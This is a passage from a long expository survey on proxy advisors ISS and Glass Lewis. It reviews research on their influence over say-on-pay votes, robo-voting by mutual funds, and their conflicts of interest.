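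The first argument requires the causal effect and the raw gap to be nearly equal, and the estimate of the causal effect is too imprecise to show that they are. If the true effect were 18 points, a considerable part of the raw gap could come from shareholders who independently agree with ISS. The advice could also be useful to small investors, who might otherwise vote with management every time.

Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch found little sign that ISS judges pay plans by the uniform rules critics complain about. They compared 144 plans that ISS opposed with 144 that it supported, looking for controversial features such as large perks or bonuses paid at the board's discretion. Nearly all of these features also appeared in plans that ISS supported. The one exception was a type of severance agreement that ISS opposed automatically when it was new or newly amended. These agreements accounted for 22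 of the 144 negative recommendations. They add that advice can take a company's circumstances into account and still be wrong.

### Why companies respond to votes they have won

Most pay plans that ISS opposes still pass, as 227 of the 256 in Malenko and Shen's data did. The vote is only advisory, but companies care about the size of the opposition, partly because ISS does. After the 2011 season, ISS announced that it would examine how companies responded when support for their pay plan fell below 70%. If the response was inadequate, ISS might oppose the next year's pay plan and the directors responsible for it.

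Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch read the 2012 filings of 269 companies whose executive pay plans ISS had opposed in 2011. Of these companies, 55% reported changing executive pay in response to the vote, and the share jumped from 32% to 72% once opposition reached about 30%. Shareholders' own views can hardly explain such a jump, because 31% opposition is not much more worrying than 29%. The average plan that ISS opposed won 69% of the vote, just under the new 70% threshold, so a negative recommendation could push a company into a second review by ISS.

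In *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, Dey, Starkweather and White (2024) used the 70% level for another regression discontinuity. Companies just below it reported more discussions with investors than companies just above it, and the difference lasted after ISS's review had ended. In a 2022 version of the paper, they also found that these companies disclosed 47% more shareholder concerns, most often about pay and how the company explained it. Two years after the vote, their chief executives' pay had fallen relative to pay at companies just above the 70% level. Glass Lewis's higher threshold had a smaller effect on engagement that faded after a year.

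ISS judges engagement by what companies disclose, so some companies may just have started reporting meetings they already held. It is harder to explain the fall in pay as a change in reporting.

A company might also try to push its vote over a threshold, which would make companies on the two sides no longer comparable. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (2025) reviews evidence that this happens at 50%, where a proposal passes or fails, and notes that a negative ISS recommendation gives management a strong reason to try. Dey and colleagues looked for an unusual cluster of results just above 70% and found none. Malenko and Shen's cutoff avoids the problem because it is based on share returns instead of votes.

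### Changing the plan before the vote

Companies can also avoid a negative recommendation by adopting practices the advisor favors before it makes one. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal studied 2,008 companies with a say-on-pay vote in 2011 and found that many had changed their pay plans beforehand in ways that suited the advisors' published policies. In a 2013 draft of their article, they report that such changes were more common when a company would otherwise have expected ISS to oppose its plan and when ISS could sway many of its shareholders' votes. They also cite a survey in which more than 70% of directors and executives said proxy advisors' policies or guidance had influenced their pay plans.

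On March 2, 2011, Disney asked shareholders to disregard ISS's recommendation against the company's pay plan. On March 18, it removed the feature ISS had mainly objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day.

Estimates of ISS's effect on votes leave out the changes companies make beforehand to win its support. A company that rewrites its pay plan to satisfy ISS gets a favorable recommendation and a comfortable majority, so its vote looks like one in which ISS made no difference.

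### Arguing with the advisor

A company often has only two or three weeks before the meeting to respond after an advisor opposes its pay plan. *Firm Responses to Proxy Advisor Recommendations* (Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek, 2025) covers 3,575 cases from 2011 to 2022 in which ISS or Glass Lewis opposed a pay plan. Companies filed a public rebuttal in 11.1% of them. The rate was 18.8% when only ISS opposed the plan and 2.4% when only Glass Lewis did, probably because Glass Lewis has fewer clients and a rebuttal would tell other shareholders about the negative recommendation. The rebuttals averaged 6,799 words, and many disputed the advisor's choice of companies for comparing pay.

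The advisor reversed its recommendation in 32 cases, about 8% of those with a rebuttal, and support in those cases was about 25 points higher. The count includes only reversals that companies mentioned in their filings, so there may have been more. Rebuttals brought no gain when the advisor kept its recommendation. When both advisors opposed the plan, companies that replied got about 5 points less support than companies that didn't.

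Companies probably didn't lose those votes because of their rebuttals. They can see early vote counts, so the ones heading for a bad result may be more likely to reply. When Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek compared companies with similar pay and other characteristics, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Rebuttals may also achieve so little because some votes are cast before companies have much time to reply. In a 2019 survey by Nasdaq and the US Chamber of Commerce, which supported tighter rules for proxy advisors, companies reported that up to 40% of their shares were voted in line with ISS within 48 hours of its recommendation.

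The 25-point gain after a reversal is close to Malenko and Shen's estimate, but it doesn't independently confirm that estimate, because a company that wins a reversal may have had a stronger case or, like Disney, may have changed its plan.

### How share prices reacted

If advisors pushed companies toward better pay plans, share prices should rise when companies comply. Researchers have measured the abnormal returns for several such events. An abnormal return is the part of a share-price change that general market movements don't explain.

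| Event | Abnormal return | Study |
|---|---|---|
| ISS opposes a pay plan | −0.5% to −0.7% | Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch |
| Company changes pay to suit advisors before its first say-on-pay vote | 0.44 points lower than for other pay changes | Larcker and colleagues |
| Company changes pay after a vote in which ISS opposed it | No detectable reaction | Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch |
| Company files a rebuttal after both advisors oppose it | +0.61% | Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek |
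| Company that ISS opposed gets just under 70% support | +2% to 3% | Dey and colleagues |

Larcker and colleagues conclude that boards gave up better pay plans to please the advisors. They blame investors, who need to vote but won't pay for enough research to produce good advice. They found no similar share price reaction to such changes in earlier years, which supports their explanation, but they concede that there are others. A board that rewrites its pay plan just before a vote may reveal that it expected trouble, which could also lower the share price.

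Dey and colleagues have the cleaner comparison, since chance largely decides whether a company gets 69% or 71% support. Their result suggests that shareholders welcome the pressure ISS puts on companies after a poor vote. This is compatible with what Larcker and colleagues found, because the two studies look at different kinds of pressure. Companies that changed their plans in advance were trying to fit a published policy, while companies below 70% had to talk to their own shareholders. Investors could reasonably dislike changes made to fit a policy and still value those talks. Dey and colleagues don't claim to know whether proxy advisors create value overall, or how much engagement would be best.

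The fall in share price when ISS opposes a plan is also ambiguous. Investors may have learned that the plan was bad, or they may have expected ISS's opposition to cause the company trouble. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch favor the first explanation, but Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek later wrote that the earlier study could not fully rule out the second.

### Does the 2011 estimate still hold?

Nobody can repeat Malenko and Shen's test on recent votes, because ISS dropped the rule in 2012. Even for 2010 and 2011, the test applies directly only to companies near the cutoff, whose returns were close to the industry median. If a company's shares had collapsed while executive pay soared, many shareholders might have voted against the pay without any advice. The raw gap was between 23 and 25 points across different groups of companies, which is some reason to think the effect was similar away from the cutoff.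 Malenko and Shen are more cautious about other ballot items, since an investor who follows ISS on pay may study a merger closely.

The raw gap has also stayed about the same over time. Malenko and Shen found a gap of 28.7 points in 2013 and 27.7 in 2014. *Staying Alive*, an analysis by the consultancy Teneo (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026), found a gap of 26 points at S&P 500 companies in 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026. It concludes that ISS's influence has not waned.

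That may be true, but changes in these gaps are poor evidence of changes in influence. ISS supported 46% of social shareholder proposals in 2024 and only 13% in 2026, and between 2025 and 2026 the gap in support for such proposals grew from 18 to 24 points. On governance proposals, ISS's support rose from 55% to 66%, and the gap shrank from 35 to 23 points. Both changes could have happened with no change in how many investors follow ISS, because the gap can widen when an advisor backs only a few, already popular proposals and narrow when it adds less popular ones.

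Comparisons of this kind will be harder to make for Glass Lewis after it stops issuing benchmark recommendations in 2027, because it will no longer have a single position to compare with the votes.

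## What funds' voting records show about automatic voting

A company's vote total shows how much support a pay plan lost, but not which investors turned against it. US mutual funds publish their votes, so researchers can compare each fund's record with its advisor's recommendations.

At an SEC roundtable in 2018, one investment adviser called robo-voting "a red herring" and said it didn't exist. But Matsusaka and Shu, who quote the remark in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that about a third of US fund families were robo-voting in 2021.

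### Counting robo-voters

A researcher counting robo-voters has to know each fund's advisor and what that advisor recommended, and then decide how much agreement to treat as automatic. Funds rarely name their advisor, so Matsusaka and Shu used Shu's method to infer it from the format of the funds' Form N-PX filings. They got ISS's recommendations from a commercial database. For an earlier study, they obtained many of Glass Lewis's recommendations through a freedom-of-information request to a public pension fund.

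The cutoff has to be high because most ballot items are uncontroversial. The earlier study, *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2022), reports that at least one of the two advisors disagreed with management on only 15% of proposals. A fund that always voted with management would therefore agree with ISS at least 85% of the time without reading its advice.

Contested items, where the advisor and management disagree, show more clearly whether a fund votes automatically. Suppose a fund votes on 1,000 items, 100 of them contested, and departs from ISS only on ten of the contested ones. It agrees with ISS on 99% of all items, so a 99% cutoff would count it as a robo-voter, but it agrees on only 90% of the contested items.

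Matsusaka and Shu's robo-voting study covers more than 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021. They count a fund family (all the funds under one manager) as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes in a year matched its advisor's recommendations or management's. In 2021, 22% of families robo-voted with ISS, 4% with Glass Lewis and 6% with management. The total was 33%, which differs from the sum of these figures because of rounding. With a cutoff of 99.9%, the total falls to 20%.

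The average US fund had 1,504 items to vote on in 2017. For that many items, the lower cutoff allows 15 departures from the recommendations and the higher one allows one. So about 13% of families copied someone else's recommendations on all but a few items. Those exceptions may have been the votes they cared about most, or just errors in the data.

Data errors are a bigger problem with a 99.9% cutoff, because they can hide a fund that always votes with ISS. ISS no longer makes its recommendations public, so *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) uses estimates another researcher made from funds' votes. The estimates are 99.6% accurate for the years in which the real recommendations are available. A fund that copied ISS on every item could therefore appear to agree only 99.6% of the time, which is below the cutoff.

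Counts for earlier years are lower. In *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence*, which he sent to the SEC, Shu (2020) estimated how many customers of ISS blindly followed its recommendations in 2006 and 2017.

| Group | Period | Share that robo-voted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS customers | 2006 | 12% | Shu |
| ISS customers | 2017 | 23% | Shu |
| ISS customers | 2004–2017 | 16.5% | Matsusaka and Shu, 2022 study |
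| Glass Lewis customers | 2004–2017 | 8.3% | Matsusaka and Shu, 2022 study |
| ISS customers | 2021 | 35% | Matsusaka and Shu, robo-voting study |
| Glass Lewis customers | 2021 | 33% | Matsusaka and Shu, robo-voting study |

The table probably exaggerates the growth, because the samples differ. The 2022 study left out fund families in years when they had no recorded visits to the SEC's document website, and those families were presumably the least likely to do research. In the robo-voting study's own data, the practice grew from 2009 to 2013 and then stayed about level.

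The Manhattan Institute, which campaigns against the advisors' influence, counted 114 institutional investors that voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020. Together they controlled more than $5 trillion. The American Council for Capital Formation, which Matsusaka and Shu describe as a corporate-funded think tank, has warned that robo-voting threatens the day-to-day management of public companies.

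A manager's total assets can include bonds and foreign shares, so they are a poor guide to how many votes it casts at US companies. Matsusaka and Shu counted the votes instead. Robo-voting fund families tend to be small, and in recent years they cast about 2% of votes. Their share of the vote exceeded the winning margin in less than 2% of elections. These figures leave out pension funds, which Matsusaka and Shu suspect do a lot of robo-voting.

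### Which funds decide for themselves

Iliev and Lowry, in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015), found that over 25% of funds relied almost entirely on ISS's recommendations, while others gave them little weight. Funds relied on ISS less when they had more to gain from doing research or could do it at lower cost. When a company's shareholders included these active voters, ISS had less influence on the result, and votes were more likely to favor the outcome that raised the company's value.

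The active voters also earned higher risk-adjusted returns. That doesn't prove that researching votes pays for itself, because managers who are good at picking stocks may also tend to read proxy statements.

Shu found that mutual funds with index funds were 10% more likely than others to robo-vote with ISS. An index fund competes mainly on low fees, and any improvement at a company benefits rival funds that track the same index just as much. It therefore has little incentive to spend money on careful voting, even though it can't sell a badly run company that stays in its index.

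Convenience seems to matter too. Among funds that buy advice from both firms but vote on only one firm's platform, Shu found that those on ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those on Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Both groups had the same two sources of advice, so the difference may come from which firm filled in the ballot. It may also come from the funds' existing preferences, since a fund that trusts ISS more will probably pick ISS's platform.

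Investors that don't copy an advisor may copy someone else. Since 2023, hedge funds, banks, private wealth managers and other large institutional managers have had to disclose their say-on-pay votes. Previously, only mutual funds did. Iliev and Lowry used the new records to study 7,021 company meetings from 2023 to 2025. Most of these managers are free not to vote, and only 44% of them voted at all.

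Small mutual funds were more likely than other small institutions to vote with ISS at least 99% of the time. The other institutions tended to support management when they voted. Among private wealth managers that voted on at least ten pay plans, 63% almost always supported management. On the most disputed plans, the other small institutions supported management 15 to 27 percentage points more often than small mutual funds did. This suggests that without proxy advisors, many small funds would probably vote as the board recommends.

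### Funds that changed advisors

A fund may agree with ISS because it hired an advisor that shared its views. Shu partly addressed this by comparing investors who voted on the same director. When ISS opposed a director, its customers were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against. The difference for Glass Lewis was 13 points. The comparison holds the director's merits constant, but ISS's customers may have been harder on directors even before they hired it.

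In a 2022 study, Matsusaka and Shu compared votes by the same fund in the same year on ten common types of proposal, such as requiring an independent board chair or disclosing political lobbying. ISS's customers were 36 percentage points more likely to vote yes when ISS was in favor, and Glass Lewis's customers were 20 points more likely when Glass Lewis was. A fund's general support for such proposals wouldn't explain these gaps, because the fund would have voted yes whether or not its advisor was in favor. The gaps could still include cases where the fund and the advisor independently reached the same view of a proposal.

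A better test would study funds that changed advisors for reasons unrelated to their views. Matsusaka and Shu came close with 19 funds that switched to their new owner's advisor after another fund family took them over. With ISS as their advisor, these funds were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to support proposals of the ten types than with neither ISS nor Glass Lewis. The estimate for Glass Lewis was similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

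However, a takeover changes more than the advisor. The new owner may have its own views on voting and its own staff to carry them out, and either could explain a shift of a few points. Matsusaka and Shu call the result only suggestive because the sample is small.

### Did advice lead funds to informed votes?

Funds might reasonably follow an advisor if its recommendations match the votes the funds would cast after doing their own research. The rest of the 2022 study tests whether the recommendations match those votes, using over 6 million votes by 155 fund families on 305,709 ballot items from 2004 to 2017.

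Matsusaka and Shu treated a fund family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the company's proxy statement from the SEC's website before the meeting. They identified who downloaded each statement by matching internet addresses in the site's server logs to fund families. Their test uses the votes of informed funds as the guide to what funds want, so it doesn't assume that funds want to maximize profits.

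For each item, Matsusaka and Shu checked whether a proxy advisor's advice moved funds' votes in the same direction as information did. Suppose that 60% of funds with neither information nor advice support a proposal, compared with 45% of informed funds. If 52% of Glass Lewis's customers support it, Glass Lewis's advice has moved votes in the same direction as information. If 68% of ISS's customers support it, ISS's advice has moved votes in the opposite direction. Glass Lewis's advice moved votes in the same direction as information 54% of the time, and ISS's advice did so 47% of the time. The mismatch was greatest on proposals to disclose lobbying, where ISS's advice moved votes in the opposite direction in 72% of cases.

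Matsusaka and Shu conclude that ISS's advice often distorted its customers' votes. They suspect that ISS slanted its recommendations toward socially responsible funds, which fits the theory that an advisor caters to the customers who care most. But ISS's advice seems to have been mostly unrelated to what funds learned from the filings. If it were entirely unrelated, the two would point the same way about half the time. The observed rate of 47% is close to that, although over so many items the difference is statistically significant. The evidence of distortion is stronger for particular issues such as lobbying.

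Downloads may also be a poor measure of how informed a fund is. On the ten common types of proposal, funds that had downloaded the filing were 14 percentage points less likely to vote yes. The gap shrank to 3 points when Matsusaka and Shu adjusted for differences between proposals and for each fund's general tendencies in a given year. Much of the original gap may therefore come from what kind of fund reads filings, and on which proposals, rather than from what the fund learns by reading them.

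Funds that read the filing were also 8.7 points more likely to side with management on shareholder proposals. Matsusaka and Shu consider this difference small and find none in director elections, but it means that the "informed" votes on shareholder proposals lean toward management.

Matsusaka and Shu also tried to isolate the effect of reading by using circumstances that affect whether a fund visits the website, such as a meeting in the busy spring season. They estimated that reading the filing lowers support by 88 to 114 percentage points. A fall of more than 100 points is impossible, so this check gives little reassurance. The study is reasonable evidence that ISS's advice was a poor substitute for reading the filing, but much weaker evidence that ISS's customers would have voted differently had they read it.

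### Automatic votes under a fund's own policy

All of these studies compare votes with the advisor's benchmark policy. Hu and colleagues object that many investors write a custom policy, so an automatic vote may carry out a decision the investor made earlier. Their data come from Glass Lewis's voting platform, cover 333 institutions and 25,046 funds from 2011 to 2017, and include each ballot's submission date.

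Most of the funds had set the platform to submit their ballots four days before the meeting unless someone intervened. Hu and colleagues count a ballot as automatic if it was submitted on that preset day, and by this measure 64% were automatic. For funds without a custom policy, 95.4% of automatic ballots matched the Glass Lewis benchmark on every item. For funds with a custom policy, 74.5% matched, and the share fell to 58.6% when the ballot included an environmental or social proposal.

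A fund with a custom policy can often depart from its advisor's benchmark without anyone looking at a ballot. Among funds that voted by hand less than 10% of the time, those with custom policies departed from the benchmark on roughly 20% of their ballots, compared with about 5% for the others. The funds with custom policies would look like active voters in public records, so the usual counts miss some automatic voting.

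Custom policies can also make a fund look more deferential than it is. Glass Lewis classes 28.5% of the institutions as "low" customizers, meaning they make a few changes to the benchmark. Their automatic ballots matched the benchmark 80% to 90% of the time. Meetings had ten items on average in the 2022 study by Matsusaka and Shu. With ten items per ballot, a fund that matched the benchmark on 90% of its ballots and differed on one item in each of the others would agree on 99% of all items and count as a robo-voter.

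Funds with more heavily customized policies matched on 67% of automatic ballots. On the same assumption, they would agree on about 97% of items, which is below the cutoff. So custom policies can plausibly explain agreement of around 99%, but are less likely to explain 99.9%.

Even a fund that copies the benchmark exactly may have chosen it deliberately. Hu and colleagues find that funds are less likely to pay for a custom policy when their views are close to Glass Lewis's, as one would expect if they had compared their views with the advisor's. But a fund that didn't care how it voted would also have no reason to pay for a custom policy.

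Automatic voting can leave staff more time for difficult votes. Funds in the study voted by hand more often when Glass Lewis opposed management, and the increase was 5 points larger among funds with custom policies. Hu and colleagues suggest that these funds give routine items less attention so they can focus on more important ones, but acknowledge that investors who care more about voting may be more likely both to write a custom policy and to study contested items.

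A high rate of agreement with ISS is weak evidence on its own that a fund votes automatically. Suppose two funds each vote on 1,000 items, including 100 on which ISS opposes management. Fund A has ISS apply the ISS benchmark policy with one change, a higher limit on how many boards a director may sit on, and submit every ballot automatically. The change reverses ten votes. Fund B follows the benchmark policy on the 900 items where ISS supports management, but its staff research the other 100 and disagree with ISS on ten of them. Both funds vote with the benchmark policy on 990 items.

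| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes the platform submits without review | 1,000 | 900 |
| Votes the fund's staff decide after research | 0 | 100 |
| Votes that differ from ISS's benchmark | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement on all items | 99% | 99% |
| Agreement on contested items | 90% | 90% |

Fund A made one decision before the season began, while Fund B made 100 during it. A reader can't tell the funds apart by looking only at contested items. Submission dates would show the difference, because all of Fund A's ballots would go in on the preset day, but Form N-PX doesn't include those dates.

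The difference could matter legally. Investors who act together as a "group" must disclose their holdings once these total more than 5% of a company. According to *Robo-Voting* (2025), SEC Commissioner Uyeda raised the possibility in December 2025 that funds using a proxy advisor to decide their votes might form such a group, depending on the facts. Matching votes alone could not show that funds had formed a group, since Fund B's votes match ISS's mostly because its staff reached the same conclusions.

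### How much herding the records support

Mutual funds that copy an advisor on nearly everything are common but cast few votes. In the example with 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time whether there are two followers or none. If herding does serious damage, it must involve many more votes than these funds cast.

Many more investors probably follow ISS than the fund families that robo-vote. If those families hold about 2% of the votes, they can't account for the 25-point fall in support that Malenko and Shen estimate when ISS opposes a pay plan. Even if that estimate is several times too high, most of the effect has to come from other investors. Some are pension funds and other institutions missing from the mutual fund data. Others may be what Matsusaka and Shu call partial robo-voters, which decide a few issues themselves and delegate the rest. A fund that decides 5% of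 its votes and copies ISS on the other 95% can fall below the 99% cutoff, and its public record doesn't show which votes it copied.

The largest index funds don't appear to vote automatically. Hu (2026) recalculated the results of more than 600,000 ballot items from 2005 to 2025 as if index funds had followed a proxy advisor or management, and thousands of outcomes changed. So index funds must have departed from those recommendations on many close votes. The calculation also shows that many outcomes would depend on a single source of advice if the largest funds adopted one.

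It is hard to tell how much of funds' agreement with ISS is herding, because a fund that reaches ISS's view independently has the same public voting record as one that lets ISS decide. To tell them apart, researchers would need clients' policies and the platforms' submission logs, which the advisors rarely release. Glass Lewis gave Hu and colleagues anonymized logs, but not the custom policies themselves.

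## Indirect tests and interviews on advisors' conflicts of interest

An investor who follows a proxy advisor relies on it to judge each ballot on the merits. But ISS and Glass Lewis have customers and owners who may prefer a particular result. It is hard to tell whether these preferences change the firms' recommendations, mainly because neither firm publishes the names of the companies that pay it.

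### Who pays the advisor and who owns it

The best-known conflict comes from consulting. A company can hire ISS-Corporate, which is in the same group as ISS, to help with its executive pay, and ISS then advises investors how to vote on that pay. ISS might judge these companies' pay more leniently so that they keep hiring ISS-Corporate.

An advisor can also profit from keeping its standards secret, even if it treats all companies alike. Companies need shareholder approval for plans that pay staff in new shares, because the new shares dilute existing holdings. ISS sets a limit on the dilution it will accept, but companies have to pay ISS to find out what the limit is. Copland and colleagues cite a study of 4,230 such plans from 2004 to 2010, in which about a third came within 1% of ISS's limit. Of those, 96% were just below it. Many companies had apparently paid to learn the limit and designed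 their plans around it.

Owners are another possible source of bias. Two Canadian pension funds owned Glass Lewis until 2021, and a pension fund with shares in a company may care how other investors vote there. The private-equity firm Peloton Capital Management and the investor Stephen Smith then bought Glass Lewis, which has since merged with a sustainability-data company, as Dina (2026) reported in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns ISS. Under ISS's *Policy on Non-Interference and Potential Conflicts of Interest Related to Deutsche Börse* (2021), a listed company counts as affiliated if, for example, one of its directors sits on Deutsche Börse's executive board.

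Advisors' own directors can have similar ties. In December 2025, Glass Lewis published a report on Saudi Tadawul Group, a stock exchange operator whose board included a Glass Lewis director. Glass Lewis' *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research & Analysis* describes how the firm kept him out of the analysis and disclosed the connection on the report's first page.

Investor clients may also want particular results. Some of ISS's investor clients are themselves listed companies or sponsor shareholder proposals, according to ISS's *Policy Regarding Disclosure of Significant Relationships* (2024). An advisor that opposes a client's proposal risks annoying that client.

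According to Glass Lewis' *Policies and Procedures for Managing and Disclosing Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the firm discloses a client's activism only if it knows about the activism and the client provides more than 5% of its annual revenue. That threshold is high. Glass Lewis has more than 1,300 investor clients, so even if they supplied all its revenue, a client would have to pay about 65 times the average to reach 5%.

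Consulting fees give an advisor a reason to support management, while activist clients give it a reason to oppose management. Critics can therefore accuse ISS of being too soft on companies and too friendly to activists, and both criticisms could be correct on different ballot items.

### The missing client list

The obvious test is to compare ISS's recommendations for companies that buy its consulting with those for similar companies that don't, but researchers can't do this without knowing who the clients are. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI Might Make a Great Proxy Adviser*, Lee and Souther instead used companies that voluntarily report hiring a governance consultant. They found signs that consultants sway ISS, but those consultants may have no connection with ISS.

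Li, a finance professor, told the online magazine ProMarket that ISS's compliance document allowed institutional clients to request the list of corporate clients to check for conflicts. ISS gave him the list but did not let him use it for research, so he had to use company size instead, assuming that large companies were more likely to buy consulting.

### What ISS did when a rival arrived

Li (2016), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, studied what happened after Glass Lewis started covering companies that ISS already covered. ISS had been almost alone in the market for nearly 20 years. Glass Lewis at that time sold advice only to investors, so investors could now compare ISS's advice with that of a firm that had no consulting clients. If ISS had been lenient toward its consulting clients, it would then have a reason to become stricter, especially with large companies.

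Li compared the change in ISS's recommendations at large companies with the change at other companies. Suppose ISS opposed 15% of pay plans in both groups before Glass Lewis arrived, and afterward opposed 20.3% at large companies and 16% at the others. The increases are 5.3 and 1 percentage points. Subtracting the second from the first removes any general change in how strict ISS was and leaves an estimated effect of 4.3 points.

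Li did find an effect of 4.3 points for pay plans. ProMarket's account gives the results for other ballot items too.

| Ballot item | Change at large companies, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Shareholder proposals | ISS supported 11.9 points more |
| Executive pay plans | ISS opposed 4.3 points more |
| Management proposals on share capital | ISS opposed 2.9 points more |
| Management proposals on governance | ISS opposed 2.7 points more |
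| Uncontested director elections | No detectable difference |

ISS opposed 19% of pay plans and 12% of share-capital proposals overall, so those two changes amount to roughly a quarter of its usual rate of opposition. A rival's arrival doesn't make a pay plan worse, so if ISS had already been judging large companies as strictly as it thought right, it would have had little reason to change its advice.

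ISS's clients may have deserved their more favorable recommendations because its consultants gave them good advice. Li replies that this can't explain why the advantage shrank when Glass Lewis appeared, since the clients' plans would have been just as good as before.

Glass Lewis was also more likely to choose to cover companies where investors had disagreed with ISS, and ISS might have become stricter with those companies anyway. According to the journal abstract of *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, however, neither earlier bias at ISS nor the cost of adding a company to Glass Lewis's coverage accounts for the results.

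Using company size as a stand-in for consulting is a more serious weakness. It could make the estimate too small. If, for example, 60% of large companies and 20% of the others were clients, a 4.3-point difference between the groups would imply an effect of almost 11 points on clients (4.3 ÷ 0.4). But size could also matter for reasons unrelated to consulting. More investors own shares in large companies, so ISS may have had more customers to lose to Glass Lewis if its advice on those companies looked weak. Li's results are good evidence that ISS had been softer on large companies before it faced competition, but weaker evidence that consulting fees were the reason.

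The pattern across ballot items gives some support to Li's interpretation. He found no general effect for director reelections, where ISS's guidelines are relatively clear and leave less room for favoritism. He found one for first-time nominees and for directors at poorly performing companies, where the right vote is less obvious. Potential bias was also almost three percentage points less likely at companies that activist investors had targeted the year before.

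An advisor can also gain from opposing management too often, so ISS's new strictness was not necessarily an improvement. Li therefore took the proposals on which he suspected ISS had been too lenient and compared those that barely passed with those that barely failed. Where the proposals passed, the companies later performed slightly worse and paid their executives more than their circumstances would predict. The suspected leniency clearly benefited executives and seems to have hurt shareholders slightly.

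The 2.7 points in the table measure how often ISS changed its recommendation, not how many votes moved. The recommendation stayed the same for most companies, but a company that lost ISS's support might have lost far more than 2.7% of the vote. It is therefore misleading to illustrate how much such changes could matter, as ProMarket does, with Hewlett-Packard's 2002 purchase of Compaq, which shareholders approved by 838 million votes to 793 million.

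Li doubts that competition can remove the problem completely. Some funds may prefer Glass Lewis's advice but buy from ISS because the market leader's name offers more protection in a lawsuit. Researchers also can't easily repeat his test today. Glass Lewis covered 22,648 companies in 2025, which leaves few large ones for it to start covering, and it now has corporate customers of its own.

### What directors and pay consultants say

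Interviews can show how companies experience the advisors' influence. *Information Intermediary or De Facto Standard Setter* (Hayne and Vance, 2019) draws on 37 interviews with directors, human-resources executives and pay consultants, mainly at medium-sized and large listed companies. It also covers how people at the advisory firms saw their role.

Interviewees overwhelmingly thought the advisors were telling them what to do. Boards sometimes adopted practices they considered wrong for their company, even when no advisor had criticized the company and shareholders had not voted against its pay plans. Interviewees often attributed choices to the advisors, such as tying pay to total shareholder return and dropping "tax gross-ups", in which the company pays an executive's tax bill on a benefit.

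Hayne and Vance conclude that advisors are susceptible to conflicts of interest and generally give one-size-fits-all advice. Their interviews are weak evidence about conflicts. A director may suspect ISS of favoring its consulting clients, but sees few of ISS's decisions and usually can't check. Independent pay consultants may compete with ISS-Corporate for work, so they may not be impartial.

The finding on uniform advice seems to conflict with Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, who found that ISS supported many pay plans with the same controversial features as plans it opposed. Both findings could be right, because a board that reads ISS's guidelines months before the vote can't know whether an analyst would make an exception, so it may treat them as fixed rules.

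Despite these complaints, interviewees thought that advisors had improved executive pay overall by making it more transparent, holding boards to account and encouraging companies to talk to shareholders. This praise is more persuasive than the complaints, since people whose work the advisors criticize have little reason to flatter them. It is also consistent with the evidence from Larcker and colleagues that share prices reacted badly when companies changed their pay plans to suit the advisors, because a company can explain its pay better and still have a worse plan.

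### Fund managers have conflicts too

In 2003, the SEC accepted independent voting advice as a way to handle fund managers' own conflicts, such as running the retirement plan of a company whose shares they vote. *Business Ties and Proxy Voting by Mutual Funds* (Davis and Kim, 2007) found evidence of this problem: fund families with more business from companies sided with management more often. It did not find that funds treated their own clients better than other companies. Perhaps managers who wanted corporate business were friendly to every company, or companies preferred to hire managers who were already friendly.

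*Ties That Bind* (Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, 2016) did find favoritism toward particular clients. In votes from 2003 to 2011, fund families were more likely to support management at companies that gave them business. The link appeared only on shareholder proposals and was stronger when the result was fairly close, which is when a fund family's votes can help a client most.

The link remained after they adjusted for what ISS had recommended. Advice alone didn't remove the conflict, because managers could ignore it when a client's interests were at stake. Following ISS automatically would take away that freedom, but the votes would then be subject to ISS's own conflicts. ProMarket adds that managers who depend on companies for retirement-plan business may be content with ISS because it is lenient toward management. That is speculation, but it would explain why these managers don't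 demand stricter advice.

### Firewalls and published guidelines

Advisors reply that they keep their consulting separate from their research and that their published guidelines prevent favoritism. ISS says it has policies to limit conflicts arising from ISS-Corporate's work. Glass Lewis says it does not tell its research staff which companies buy its corporate services, and that they don't see the resulting work.

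Such a firewall can stop an analyst from doing a favor for a known client. It is less useful against general leniency toward large companies, since an analyst can guess that a large company is more likely to be a client. It also can't remove the firm's interest in writing guidelines that companies will pay for help meeting. ISS had procedures for containing conflicts in 2004, when the SEC staff let investment advisers rely on a review of them. If Li is right that consulting explains his results, those procedures did not fully work.

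The second defense is stronger where the guidelines are specific. If ISS publishes a rule against directors who sit on more than five boards, anyone can check whether it applied the rule to a client. Li found no general effect in director elections, which supports this argument.

But many guidelines are less specific. Lee and Souther classified ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021 and found that the share calling for case-by-case decisions rose from less than 20% to nearly 60%. That category included rules with stated conditions, so the figure overstates how much was left to analysts' judgment. For 2026, ISS also stopped supporting most requests for climate and diversity disclosures by default and began judging them individually, as Bloomberg Government's *Proxy Advisor ISS Retreats From Blanket ESG Voting Policy* (2025) reported.

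Critics of uniform rules should welcome more case-by-case decisions, but those decisions also make favoritism harder to detect. When ISS supports one company's plan and opposes another company's similar plan, an outsider can't easily tell whether the analyst found a relevant difference or favored a client.

Investors can also check for conflicts themselves. ISS's corporate client list was available to its institutional clients when Li asked for it, and Glass Lewis discloses significant conflicts on the cover of its reports. Neither disclosure helps if the platform submits the ballot before anyone has opened the report.

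### The consulting businesses since 2025

Glass Lewis no longer offers the kind of consulting that critics object to most. From 2021 until October 2025, it sold companies advice on their share-based pay plans. During that time it put a conflict notice on every report about a North American company, so readers couldn't tell from the notice which companies had paid for advice.

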